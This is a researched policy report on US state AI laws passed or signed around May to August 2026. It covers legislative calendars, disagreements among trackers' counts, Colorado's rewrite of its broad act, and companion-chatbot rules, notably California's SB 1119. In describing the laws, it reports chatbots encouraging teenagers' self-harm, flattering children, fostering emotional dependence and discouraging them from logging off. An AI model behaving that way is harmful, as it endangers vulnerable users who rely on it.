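# US state AI laws from May to August 2026

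## How do US states make AI law, and what had they passed before May 2026?

Most American law on artificial intelligence is state law. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so the duties of a company that runs a chatbot, screens job applicants with software or sells an image generator depend largely on the states where it does business. State legislatures began working seriously on AI in 2024. Between May and August 2026 they added laws on companion chatbots (chatbots built to keep up a social or emotional relationship with the user), fake nude images, automated hiring, prices set from personal data and the most capable AI models. It is hard to judge whether lawmaking really sped up that summer without knowing when legislatures sit and how long governors can take to act on a bill, because the dates of state laws depend on these schedules as much as on legislators' interest in AI.

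### From bill to law

The steps are similar across the country, and the Washington State Legislature's *How a bill becomes a law* describes a typical sequence. A legislator files a bill in one of two chambers, the House or the Senate. A committee on that subject may approve the bill, rewrite it, reject it or let it die by taking no action. A rules committee then chooses which of the remaining bills reach the floor, where members debate changes and take a final vote. The bill then goes through the same steps in the second chamber. If that chamber changes the text, the two must agree on one version before it goes to the governor.

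State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, and 144 of them became law, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or take no action. In Washington, two-thirds of both chambers can override a veto. The governor there has five days to act, or twenty if the bill arrives in the last days of the session, and a bill on which the governor takes no action becomes law. Other states differ a good deal in their deadlines and in what happens when the governor doesn't act. According to LegiScan's *Governor Deadlines & Effective Dates*, the governor of Illinois has 60 days, and in about a dozen states a bill fails if the governor takes no action after the legislature has adjourned, which is known as a pocket veto. A bill that has passed both chambers therefore counts as enacted only once the governor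 has signed it or let it become law without a signature.

A signed law may not apply right away, because its duties begin on its effective date, which can fall months or years after the signature. The default is the following January 1 in California and the following July 1 in Idaho, but a bill can set a later date. Idaho's spring 2026 chatbot law, S 1297, takes effect on July 1, 2027 (PRIA, *Idaho S 1297*, 2026). The delay also matters politically, because a legislature can use it to postpone or rewrite a law before any company has to obey it.

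### The calendar

Most state legislatures convene in January, and many have a legal limit on session length. Alabama's legislature gets 30 working days within 105 calendar days, according to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*. A bill that has not passed when a session adjourns must wait for the next one unless the state holds a special session.

The National Conference of State Legislatures' *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026) lists regular sessions in 46 states. Twenty-one of those sessions ended before May 1, ten more in May and five in June. North Carolina adjourned on July 31, California on August 31 and Pennsylvania on November 30. The other seven states, including Illinois, New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts, have legislatures that meet throughout the year. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas had no regular session because they hold one only in odd-numbered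 years.

Fifteen sessions closed in May and June, and governors kept signing bills for weeks afterwards, so it is normal to see many new laws in early summer. It is fairer to compare May to August with the same months of an earlier year, though even this comparison is rough because Texas and three other states meet only every second year. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) forecast that the missing and shortened sessions, together with the November elections, would slow the states down in 2026.

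California's legislature finishes late in the year. The state constitution requires it to pass most bills by August 31 in election years, and in odd-numbered years the leaders of the two chambers usually pick a deadline in September, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *State Budget Process and Legislative Process*. Under the California State Assembly's *2026 Legislative Calendar* (2026), the last two weeks of August went almost entirely to floor votes, the governor had until September 30 to sign or veto bills, and the resulting laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Any California bills from the summer of 2026 that became law therefore did so in the autumn.

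New York is slower still. Governor Kathy Hochul has only ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill once it formally reaches her desk, but legislative leaders usually hold bills back until her office asks for them, as the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025) describes. Her staff can therefore spread hundreds of bills over the second half of the year and leave the hard ones for December. Of the 856 bills the legislature passed in 2025, Hochul had signed 713 and vetoed 140 by December 22, according to City & State's *Hochul’s year-end vetoes and signatures* (2025). She signed many of them in exchange for the legislature's promise to pass agreed changes early the next year. So a New York AI bill that passed in June may stay in doubt for six months, and its final requirements for companies may differ from those legislators first voted for.

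### Trifectas, attorneys general and preemption

A party has a trifecta when it holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. In California, for example, Democrats hold the governorship and won majorities of 30 to 10 in the Senate and 60 to 19 in the Assembly, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 California legislative session*. A trifecta makes it easier to pass a contested bill, though AI has not divided the parties neatly. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found in *The State of State AI* that Democrats introduced more than three-quarters of the AI bills they tracked in 2025, but Republicans introduced nearly 41% of those that governors signed.

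A state's attorney general, its chief lawyer, usually takes companies to court for breaking laws of this kind. Some laws also require the attorney general to write detailed rules. Others give injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue for themselves. Idaho's S 1297 relies on the attorney general. Oregon's chatbot law, SB 1546, gives that office no role and can be enforced only through private suits, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law*.

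Congress could preempt, or override, the states' AI laws by passing a federal law on the same matter. It has not done so, and in 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Colorado's broad act and the narrower laws of 2025

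Two early statutes show the range of what a state can attempt. Utah's SB 149, which took effect on May 1, 2024, mostly extended existing consumer protection law to AI and added a few disclosure duties. That same month, Colorado passed SB 205, which went much further by putting duties on both the builders and the users of "high-risk" AI in decisions about things like jobs, housing and credit. The law firm Cooley (2026) called it one of the first comprehensive state AI regimes.

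Colorado's SB 205 was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. According to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025), technology companies objected to its scope and doubted that it could work, and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, came to favor a pause on state AI laws so that Congress could write a national law. Colorado's legislature met in special session from August 21 to 26, 2025, with AI as one of two subjects, and delayed the act to June 30, 2026. In March 2026, a working group led by the governor's office proposed replacing it.

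No other state followed Colorado in 2025. Legislatures considered dozens of bills against algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment of people by automated systems) that year, but Brennen and colleagues report that every comprehensive one failed. Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094. Connecticut's Senate removed most of the substance of SB 2, which still did not become law. Gluck and colleagues attribute the failures to opposition from industry and free-market groups, who warned of lost competitiveness and likened the bills to the European Union's AI Act. Civil society groups replied that the resemblance was superficial and that the American bills were far narrower. Brennen and colleagues also blame the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programs, which made "algorithmic discrimination" a politically awkward heading for a bill. The two explanations are compatible, and both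 seem plausible to some degree.

States instead passed mostly narrow laws. Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy (HB 1806), Utah regulated mental health chatbots (HB 452), and California and New York enacted the first laws on companion chatbots. Texas passed a general AI act, HB 149, but only after legislators had removed many of its mandates on private companies.

The year's total was nevertheless well above 2024's and may have been a record. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, gives the center's count, which is the fullest: 159 AI laws and 37 laws on data centers, with 46 states enacting at least one AI law. MultiState counted 144 AI laws, up from 99 in 2024. Gluck and colleagues counted only bills likely to affect private companies and found 210, of which about 9% had become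 law. The counts differ because the trackers define "AI law" differently, so years can be compared safely only within one tracker's series.

A large total can also mislead about how much the laws ask of anyone. MultiState sorted its 144 laws by what they do:

| What the 2025 laws do | Number |
|---|---|
| Restrict particular uses of AI, chiefly deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) | 67 |
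| Put mandates on private developers or deployers of AI | 28 |
| Contain no mandate, for instance setting up a study group | 27 |
| Put mandates on government bodies only | 22 |

Roughly one law in five, 28 in all, imposed requirements on companies that build AI (developers) or use it on customers, workers or patients (deployers). Most of those 28 were also narrow, applying to only one profession or one use.

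The main exceptions are laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (S 6953) require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act is also an example of how New York's legislative calendar works. The legislature passed it in 2025, and Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026.

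### January to April 2026

Legislators returned in January 2026 with more AI bills than ever. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 240 new bills by February 1, in addition to those carried over from 2025. More than 60 bills in 30 states dealt mainly with chatbots.

Several state AI bills failed early in 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on February 12 the White House sent Utah legislators a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill on AI transparency and children's safety. Utah's session closed on March 6 and the bill did not become law. In Florida, the House declined to take up an AI "bill of rights" that Governor Ron DeSantis, also a Republican, had made a priority. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) described Republican lawmakers in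 several states as wary of angering the president, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) covered the stalled bills on March 11. Virginia's Democratic majority also shelved or killed more than a dozen AI bills, according to Pluribus News.

States were also advancing chatbot bills during this period. Oregon's legislature gave final approval to SB 1546 on March 5, and Washington's passed HB 2225 on March 11. Washington Governor Bob Ferguson signed HB 2225 on March 24 together with HB 1170, a law on tracing AI-generated content that Nickelsburg (2026) covered for public radio in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors*. Oregon's governor signed SB 1546 on March 31, and Idaho's S 1297 became law the same week. The Oregon law and Washington's chatbot and disclosure provisions drew on a model California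 had set the year before. HB 2225 and SB 1546 take effect on January 1, 2027.

Nebraska, the only state with a single-chamber legislature, was next. Lawmakers added a chatbot bill to LB 525, a measure on farm data, and passed the package 49 to 0 on April 10, according to LegiScan's *NE LB525* (2026). Governor Jim Pillen signed it four days later. These bills had some protection because they covered child safety, and the administration had asked Congress not to preempt state laws that protect children, as MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes. Bills on other subjects had less protection, and in early April White House officials were still pressing for changes to Republican-led AI bills in Nebraska and Tennessee, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

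Lawmaking had largely stalled for broad bills and bills on frontier models in Republican states, and MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026) still used the word "stalled" in September when looking back on the early months of the year. But it was too soon to say the same of the states in general, because only a handful of sessions had ended when Bloomberg Government published its report. At the end of April, 25 regular sessions remained open, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. Colorado's had two weeks left, and SB 205 was still set to take effect on June 30.

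## Did state AI lawmaking speed up between May and August 2026?

A midyear review from September 2026 reported that state AI lawmaking sped up from May through August, and that the new laws concentrate on the uses of AI most likely to do harm. Whether the first claim is true depends on whether "sped up" means more laws enacted per month than in early 2026, more than in the same months of 2025, or stricter requirements for companies. States very probably enacted laws faster than in the winter, but that would happen in most years because of when legislatures meet. There is no good evidence that they beat their 2025 pace, and by the fullest count they were slightly behind it at midyear. The laws became stricter on several narrow subjects, while Colorado's broad act became weaker.

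### Compared with early 2026

The speedup was clearest in laws on companion chatbots. MultiState listed six states with such laws on May 1, four of which had acted since January, and twelve by June 26. Six more states therefore passed laws in eight weeks, compared with four in the previous four months. At about the same time, Minnesota banned nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described the states in mid-June as "increasingly" regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them not to.

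The legislative calendar could produce this pattern without any change in legislators' interest. Legislatures tend to hold many final votes in the last weeks of a session, and governors sign the bills after that. If a state's session ran from January to mid-May and it passed five AI bills every year, a monthly count would show almost nothing until April and then five laws in May and June.

Any tracker will show Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI act as one law in May 2026, although a working group had made its proposal in March. The Senate approved the replacement, SB 189, by 34 votes to 1 in early May, and the session closed on May 13. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill the next day, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

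The table gives the dates of the main laws. "By" means the date is that of the tracker entry reporting the step, which may have come some weeks earlier. Maryland's law, for instance, may have been signed in April.

| Law | Passed the legislature | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 189, automated decisions | By May 13 | May 14 |
| Maryland, ban on surveillance pricing (prices set from a customer's personal data) | By May 15 | By May 15 |
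| Minnesota HF 1606, nudification tools | By June 5 | By June 5 |
| Connecticut SB 5, including AI in hiring | By July 10 | By July 10 |
| Illinois SB 315, frontier models | By May 29 | By August 3 |
| New York bills on chatbots, pricing, content labels and jobs | By June 12 | Governor has until the end of the year |
| California's package | By August 31 | September, for the bills the governor approved |

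Most of the state AI activity between May and August 2026 came in May and June. This fits the legislative calendar, since 36 of the year's 46 regular sessions had closed by the end of June. Activity then slowed until California's session ended in the last days of August. That month, MultiState was covering bills on AI job losses, most of which had stalled, and Colorado's draft regulations for laws it had already enacted. Epstein Becker Green wrote that the pace "has not slowed" since Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189, but the developments it cites are those draft regulations, a California bill that had not yet become law and a proposal in Congress.

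MultiState's September 11 assessment of the year is also weaker evidence of a fast summer than its headline suggests. The headline was that momentum had shifted back to the states. The summary supports a slow start, saying that state AI regulation stalled in early 2026 under federal pressure and industry opposition, but it describes regulation as "poised for resurgence in 2027".

### Compared with 2025

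The best year-on-year figures come from Brennen, whose center counted the laws states had enacted by July 1 of each year. The averages in the third row are calculated from the first two rows.

| By July 1 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| States with at least one new AI law | 39 | 29 |
| AI laws per enacting state | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Data center laws enacted | 27 | 28 |

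States were therefore about 10% behind 2025 on AI laws and level on data centers. But Texas and the three other states that meet only in odd-numbered years could add to the 2025 count but not the 2026 one. If each of the four had passed an average number of AI laws by July 2025, they would account for about 12 laws, which is the whole shortfall. Brennen gives no breakdown by state, so this is only an estimate, but it suggests that the states that met in both years passed AI laws at roughly the same rate.

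The number of states enacting AI laws fell by ten, and the four legislatures that did not meet can account for at most four of those. The states that did act passed more laws each. About half of the 21 states without a new AI law, including California, were still in session, so the gap was likely to narrow by December. Brennen still expected fewer states to enact AI laws in 2026 than in 2025.

Brennen's figures run from January, so they don't isolate May and June. States could have enacted more AI laws in those two months than in the same months of 2025, but only if they were more than 12 laws behind their 2025 count at the end of April. That is possible, given MultiState's account of an early stall. Confirming it would require counts from the same tracker at the end of April in both years.

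It is also not yet clear how the second half of 2026 will compare with the same period in 2025. States enacted 38 AI laws between July and December 2025, and they would need to enact 50 in those months of 2026 to match the 2025 total of 159. The full-year summary that Brennen's center publishes each December should show whether lawmaking sped up over the year, but not whether it sped up over the summer.

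Claims that states are doing more than ever don't help much to show whether lawmaking sped up, because people make them every year. Gluck and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that state legislatures had "accelerated their focus" on AI that year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a trade group for technology companies, reported in November 2025 that nearly every state had considered AI measures. A year later, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) announced almost the same finding from the group's next report, that nearly every state with an active session had introduced AI legislation. The announcement names California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York among the most active states on guardrails but gives no totals, so readers can't use it to compare the two years. CCIA also wants one national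 approach instead of differing state rules, so it has a reason to emphasize how much states are doing.

### California's August package

The largest block of summer legislation came from California. MultiState tracked 96 AI-related bills there in 2026, and fewer than half passed both chambers before the session ended. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the bills covered employers, advertisers, large online platforms, health care providers, AI developers, chatbot companies and attorneys, among others. By mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several on chatbots and independent audits. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes him acting on "a wave of tech bills" that month. By the September 30 deadline he had also signed SB 947, which limits automated firing.

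A tracker that counts bills when they pass puts this package of as many as 47 California bills in the period that ended on August 31, while one that counts them when they are signed puts them in September and leaves out any that are vetoed. The difference is large compared with Brennen's total of 109 laws nationwide in half a year.

Counting by passage also distorts the comparison with 2025. California's session ended in August in 2026 but in September in 2025, so a count of bills passed from May through August would be higher in 2026 even if California had passed exactly the same bills in both years. A claim that legislatures in particular sped up could easily be based on this count, and California's earlier deadline alone would make it look true. Counting by signature is unreliable too, because bills in New York wait a long time to be signed.

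### Why the totals differ

Trackers also define "AI law" differently. For 2025, Brennen's center counted 159 laws, MultiState counted 144, and *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) counted roughly 100, in 38 states. The highest count is more than 50% higher than the lowest, a far bigger gap than the one between Brennen's midyear counts for 2025 and 2026.

The counts differ partly because trackers include different kinds of laws. Laws on self-driving cars, facial recognition, or grants for AI training in schools concern AI in a broad sense. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* separates them from laws that put mandates on companies that build or use AI, which matter most to businesses. Brennen reports data center laws separately, and a tracker that combined them with AI laws would have 137 laws for the first half of 2026 instead of 109.

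Some counts are small because they cover only one field or selected bills. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports 29 laws in 20 states, out of more than 280 bills, but covers only health care. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which summarizes selected bills under three headings, had only four enacted entries on August 3, over a hundred fewer than the national total. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) tracks more than 200 state AI laws because it includes laws from earlier years as well as those added this year.

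Counts of bills are larger still, but they are a weaker measure of what companies must do. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and about twice as many in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 in 45 states for 2026. Disruptive Competition Project's *Halfway Through 2026* (2026) reports well over 2,000, but that figure covers all technology bills, including those on privacy and competition.

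Legislators seem to be proposing more AI bills each year, but the rise from 2025 to 2026 is uncertain. Engine and MultiState may not count the same things, and most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, so bills from 2025 can remain pending in 2026 and appear in both years' lists. In May, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed California bills that Newsom had vetoed the previous autumn. MultiState estimates that fewer than 15% of bills become law on average, so the number of proposals can rise without the number of laws rising.

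### Stricter laws

The case for acceleration is strongest if acceleration means that states began to require things they had not required before. Minnesota's law was the first to forbid online services from offering nudification tools, and Maryland's was the first to ban surveillance pricing. Illinois went beyond California and New York by requiring outside audits of frontier developers. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) describes a similar change in employment law, where early laws mostly required employers to disclose their use of AI and newer ones add audits, reports and duties to prevent discrimination.

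Brennen describes the same year quite differently on that last point, as a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, with Colorado's rewrite as the main example. According to MultiState, the rewrite, SB 189, reduced developers' obligations and removed the original act's requirements on algorithmic discrimination, but kept the transparency rules. Both descriptions can be accurate if some narrower employment laws grew stricter. But Colorado's original act was the most ambitious statute of its kind, so its weakening was an important part of the summer's lawmaking.

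Connecticut also regulated frontier model developers much less than California and New York did. It protected whistleblowers at these companies but did not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits. Engine notes that Tennessee's SB 1700 ordered a study of chatbot regulation but imposed no rules directly.

Most of the stricter rules also had not taken effect by the end of August. Minnesota's ban took effect on August 1, 2026, and Maryland's on October 1. SB 189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, Connecticut's hiring disclosures follow that October, and the Illinois audits begin in January 2028. The new requirements were substantial, but companies' current duties changed little that summer.

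### Do the new laws target harmful uses?

The review's other claim is easier to support, at least in part. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), a law firm survey dated June 18, lists automated decisions, companion chatbots, deepfakes and AI in professional services as the main subjects of new state laws. Each of these has a plausible victim. Brennen finds a shift toward child safety, consumer protection and data centers, and calls companion chatbots the most active area of the year, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws.

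Most of the year's AI laws probably concern particular uses with an identifiable risk, but Brennen's and Manatt Health's counts don't prove this or give an exact share. Brennen's 14 chatbot laws are 13% of his 109. Adding all 29 of Manatt Health's laws would raise the share to about 40%, if the two lists did not overlap and Brennen had counted all 29. The lists probably do overlap, since a law on therapy chatbots can belong to both. Including laws on sexual and political deepfakes, pricing and automated decisions would raise the share again.

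The breakdown for 2025 is more reliable. MultiState classified 47% of that year's laws as restricting particular uses, and about a third as applying only to government bodies or containing no mandate. Bills show a similar mix. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common theme among more than 1,000 bills was government's own use and management of AI, with 223. Gluck and colleagues put 14.6% of the bills they tracked under government use, 7.5% under task forces and 5.9% under investment.

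New laws concentrate on harmful uses, but states also kept passing these milder kinds in 2026. Orrick's spring list of new laws includes Idaho's S 1227 on generative AI in schools and Utah's HB 273 on classroom technology. MultiState's October survey of school policy adds an Alabama graduation requirement that covers AI, mandatory AI training for teachers in Tennessee and $500,000 for AI tutoring tools in North Carolina. Connecticut ordered studies of AI's effect on the workforce.

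The concentration began before May. At the start of the 2026 sessions, Zweifel-Keegan reported in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* that legislators preferred bills on chatbots, health systems and algorithmic pricing to broad AI acts. The evidence does not establish that the uses states regulated are the ones "most likely to do harm", because these trackers sort laws by subject and none ranks uses by risk. States acted most readily where the harm is easy to picture, such as a child in distress talking to a chatbot. They backed away from broad rules against discrimination in jobs and housing, where an unfair decision can also do serious damage.

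Sources disagree about which subject led the 2026 sessions. Epstein Becker Green wrote that health care "dominated" them, whereas Brennen gives that place to companion chatbots. Epstein Becker Green advises health care companies and employers, so it probably sees more of the health care legislation. Brennen found at least six new laws on health insurers' use of AI, in states as different as Iowa and Washington. Manatt Health's larger total suggests that Epstein Becker Green is right about volume, even if chatbots drew more attention.

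### Data centers and party

The 28 data center laws are about a fifth of the combined total, and they address the buildings' effects, mainly on electricity and water, rather than any use of AI. Until 2025, state laws on data centers mostly granted tax breaks. In the first half of 2026, Oklahoma required electric companies to create rates meant to make large customers cover the costs they cause. Alabama set up a review of large power contracts, Idaho limited the water that data centers can buy for cooling, and Washington removed a tax exemption for replacement equipment. Legislators in Maine and New York passed moratoriums on new construction. Maine's governor vetoed that state's moratorium, and New York's was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in July.

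Both parties took part in nearly all of this lawmaking. By July 1, 69% of states with a Democratic trifecta had enacted an AI law, compared with 61% of states with a Republican one. Republican trifectas enacted eight chatbot laws and Democratic trifectas enacted six. Laws on AI in mental health, licensed professions and nonconsensual intimate images were similarly spread between the parties.

Republicans and Democrats mostly did not sponsor these laws together, however. Brennen found that 31% of the AI laws enacted in 2026 had sponsors from both parties, compared with 32% in 2025. The share with primary sponsors from both parties fell from 11% to 7%. The parties addressed many of the same subjects in separate bills, but bills on frontier models still came mostly from Democrats.

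## What must companion chatbots now do, especially for children?

Most state laws on companion chatbots require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, have a plan for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and protect children from sexual content and emotional manipulation. California and New York passed bills over the summer that go much further, and their governors signed them in September and October. In 2027, California will start to limit the hours children spend with these chatbots, though parents can change the limit, and New York will forbid companies to offer children a simulated friend.

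### The cases behind the laws

Legislators relied mainly on individual cases. The best known involves Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to the news site CalMatters. California named its new law after him. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the Assembly, also cited Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

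By March 2026, at least seven families had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). The chatbot company Character.AI and Google had settled several other suits involving minors. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* mentioned those settlements in explaining the state's bill. At the signing, Governor Kathy Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he meant to harm himself. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes her as saying the chatbot had encouraged him.

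Cases like these are a good reason to require safeguards, but they can't show how common the harm is. A lawsuit gives one side's account, and a settlement doesn't establish what caused the harm. It is also unclear whether any particular rule, such as a reminder every three hours, would have prevented a death.

### The common requirements

Disclosure is the lightest of the three duties. Under SB 243, California's 2025 law, an operator (the company that offers the chatbot) must clearly disclose that the chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must always disclose this and must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. New York's 2025 law requires a reminder every three hours for all users, the public radio station WSHU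 (2025) reported.

The second duty is a crisis protocol. In California, an operator may let its chatbot engage with users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line. It must also publish the protocol's details. New York's 2025 law requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking and promptly direct the user to a crisis service, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. From July 2027, California operators must also send annual safety reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the National Law Review.

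The third group of rules, which protects minors, has grown the most. SB 243 dealt mainly with sexually explicit material. By June 2026, MultiState had also found rules against emotional manipulation and addictive engagement techniques. These cover chatbot behavior such as professing love for a child, flattering the child excessively, or discouraging the child from logging off.

### Twelve states or fourteen laws

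The counts differ because they cover different years and different kinds of law. MultiState's 12 counts states with companion chatbot laws as of June 26, 2026, including California and New York, which acted in 2025. Brennen's 14 covers only 2026, through July 1, and includes "companion-chatbot or similar laws". At most ten of MultiState's 12 states passed their first law in 2026, so Brennen counted about four that MultiState did not. Those are probably laws on related products, such as therapy chatbots, though neither tracker's summary explains the gap.

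| When enacted | Main laws |
|---|---|
| 2025 | California SB 243; New York's AI companion law |
| January to April 2026 | Idaho S 1297; Nebraska LB 525; Oregon SB 1546; Washington HB 2225 |
| May to August 2026 | Colorado HB 1263; Connecticut SB 5; Hawaii SB 3001 |
| September to October 2026 | California SB 1119; New York S 9051-B |

The autumn laws add no states to the list, because California and New York were already on it. Far more laws were proposed, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

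Washington's HB 2225 stays close to the common pattern. According to Engine, it requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human, and operators must flag and respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. Oregon's SB 1546 is enforceable only through private lawsuits. California's SB 243 already let injured users seek at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, although Engine calls Oregon's law the first chatbot law to let users sue.

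Colorado's HB 1263, the Chatbot Safety Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. In August the state's attorney general proposed rules that would require visible AI disclosures for minors and protocols for emotional dependence, MultiState reports. A dependence protocol is harder to carry out than a suicide protocol because a mention of suicide is a fairly clear signal, while dependence builds up over weeks and can look much like ordinary heavy use. Connecticut included its rules for chatbots and youth safety in the broader SB 5, according to Engine.

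Engine reports that Tennessee's SB 1493 makes it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and lets private plaintiffs claim $150,000 in damages. If this account is right, the act would be by far the harshest chatbot law in the country and, read literally, would make routine chatbot development a serious crime.

The felony provision is best treated as Engine's claim until someone confirms it in the signed text. Engine lobbies for startups and is arguing against differing state rules. On May 1, MultiState did not include Tennessee among the states with companion chatbot laws, and the Tennessee law it described in April only restricted AI systems from presenting themselves as mental health professionals. Tennessee also ordered a study of chatbot regulation in SB 1700, which would be odd after making so much chatbot development a felony.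 Legislatures often soften a bill before passing it, and summaries sometimes describe the earlier version.

### Which chatbots are covered?

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that can sustain a relationship over many interactions and meet a user's social needs, according to the law firm Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. The law exempts commercial and technical bots, such as those for customer service. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a general assistant like ChatGPT can plausibly meet it even though OpenAI does not sell it as a companion. California's legislators clearly meant to cover ChatGPT, since they named the follow-up law after one of its users.

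California's new law, SB 1119, keeps the definition and adds two exceptions. An operator's duties don't apply to colleges that offer a chatbot solely for educational use or to employers that provide one solely to their staff.

New York's new definition is much wider. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which describes nearly every modern chatbot. The exemptions for customer service, research and technical help apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. An airline's booking assistant, for example, loses its exemption if it can also discuss a customer's breakup.

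Georgia's SB 540 also has a wide scope. According to Engine, it has no exemption for chatbots embedded in other platforms, so it could apply to a game or shopping app that includes one. Oregon and Washington faced the same problem in March, when MultiState noted how hard it was to write a definition that excluded other uses of chatbots. MultiState did not list Georgia among the states with a law on May 1, so if SB 540 was signed, it was signed after that date.

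### California's route to SB 1119

In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill backed by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. The group responded with a ballot initiative, the California Kids AI Safety Act. OpenAI then proposed a rival measure modeled on a law Newsom had already signed, and the two sides merged their proposals in January 2026 (CalMatters, 2026). The merged version dropped a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation.

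Other child safety groups opposed the compromise. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that they thought it would shield technology companies from accountability. In March, EPIC and a coalition of other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully, arguing that it limited families' ability to sue and let companies write their own rules. In June, Engine still expected the Kids AI Safety Act to reach the November ballot, but its forecast was at least partly out of date because the merger had replaced the original text five months earlier. California's new limits came from the legislature rather than from a ballot measure.

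California lawmakers had two bills with the same title, and Newsom signed one of them, SB 1119, on September 10. The other, AB 2023 by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, passed the Assembly 66 to 8 in May and cleared a Senate committee on August 13, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). SB 1119, by Senator Steve Padilla, had passed the Senate 39 to 0. Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, joined Padilla as authors of SB 1119. It passed the Assembly 64 to 4 on August 31, as the California Senate's *A Victory for Children* announced, and OpenAI supported it by the time Newsom signed it.

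The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) starts with duties that apply before a chatbot reaches the public. From July 1, 2027, an operator must assess the risks that a new or substantially changed chatbot poses to children, including severe psychological harm, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Operators that admit children must also set protective defaults:

- The chatbot does not carry memories of past conversations into new ones, and it sends no push notifications.
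- A child can chat for one hour in a single session and two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots.
- Only a parent can change these settings. If the child's account has no link to a parent's account, they stay in place.

Operators must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward children. These include encouraging self-harm, engaging with obscene material, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Because the law requires reasonable measures, an operator does not automatically break it when a chatbot gives one bad reply. Outside auditors must check compliance by January 1, 2029, and every two years after that.

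SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no delayed date for the deletion. Under California's January 1 default, the old rules appear to lapse six months before most of the new ones begin. The general disclosure rule and the crisis protocol would still apply to users of all ages during those months.

### New York's ban on unsafe features

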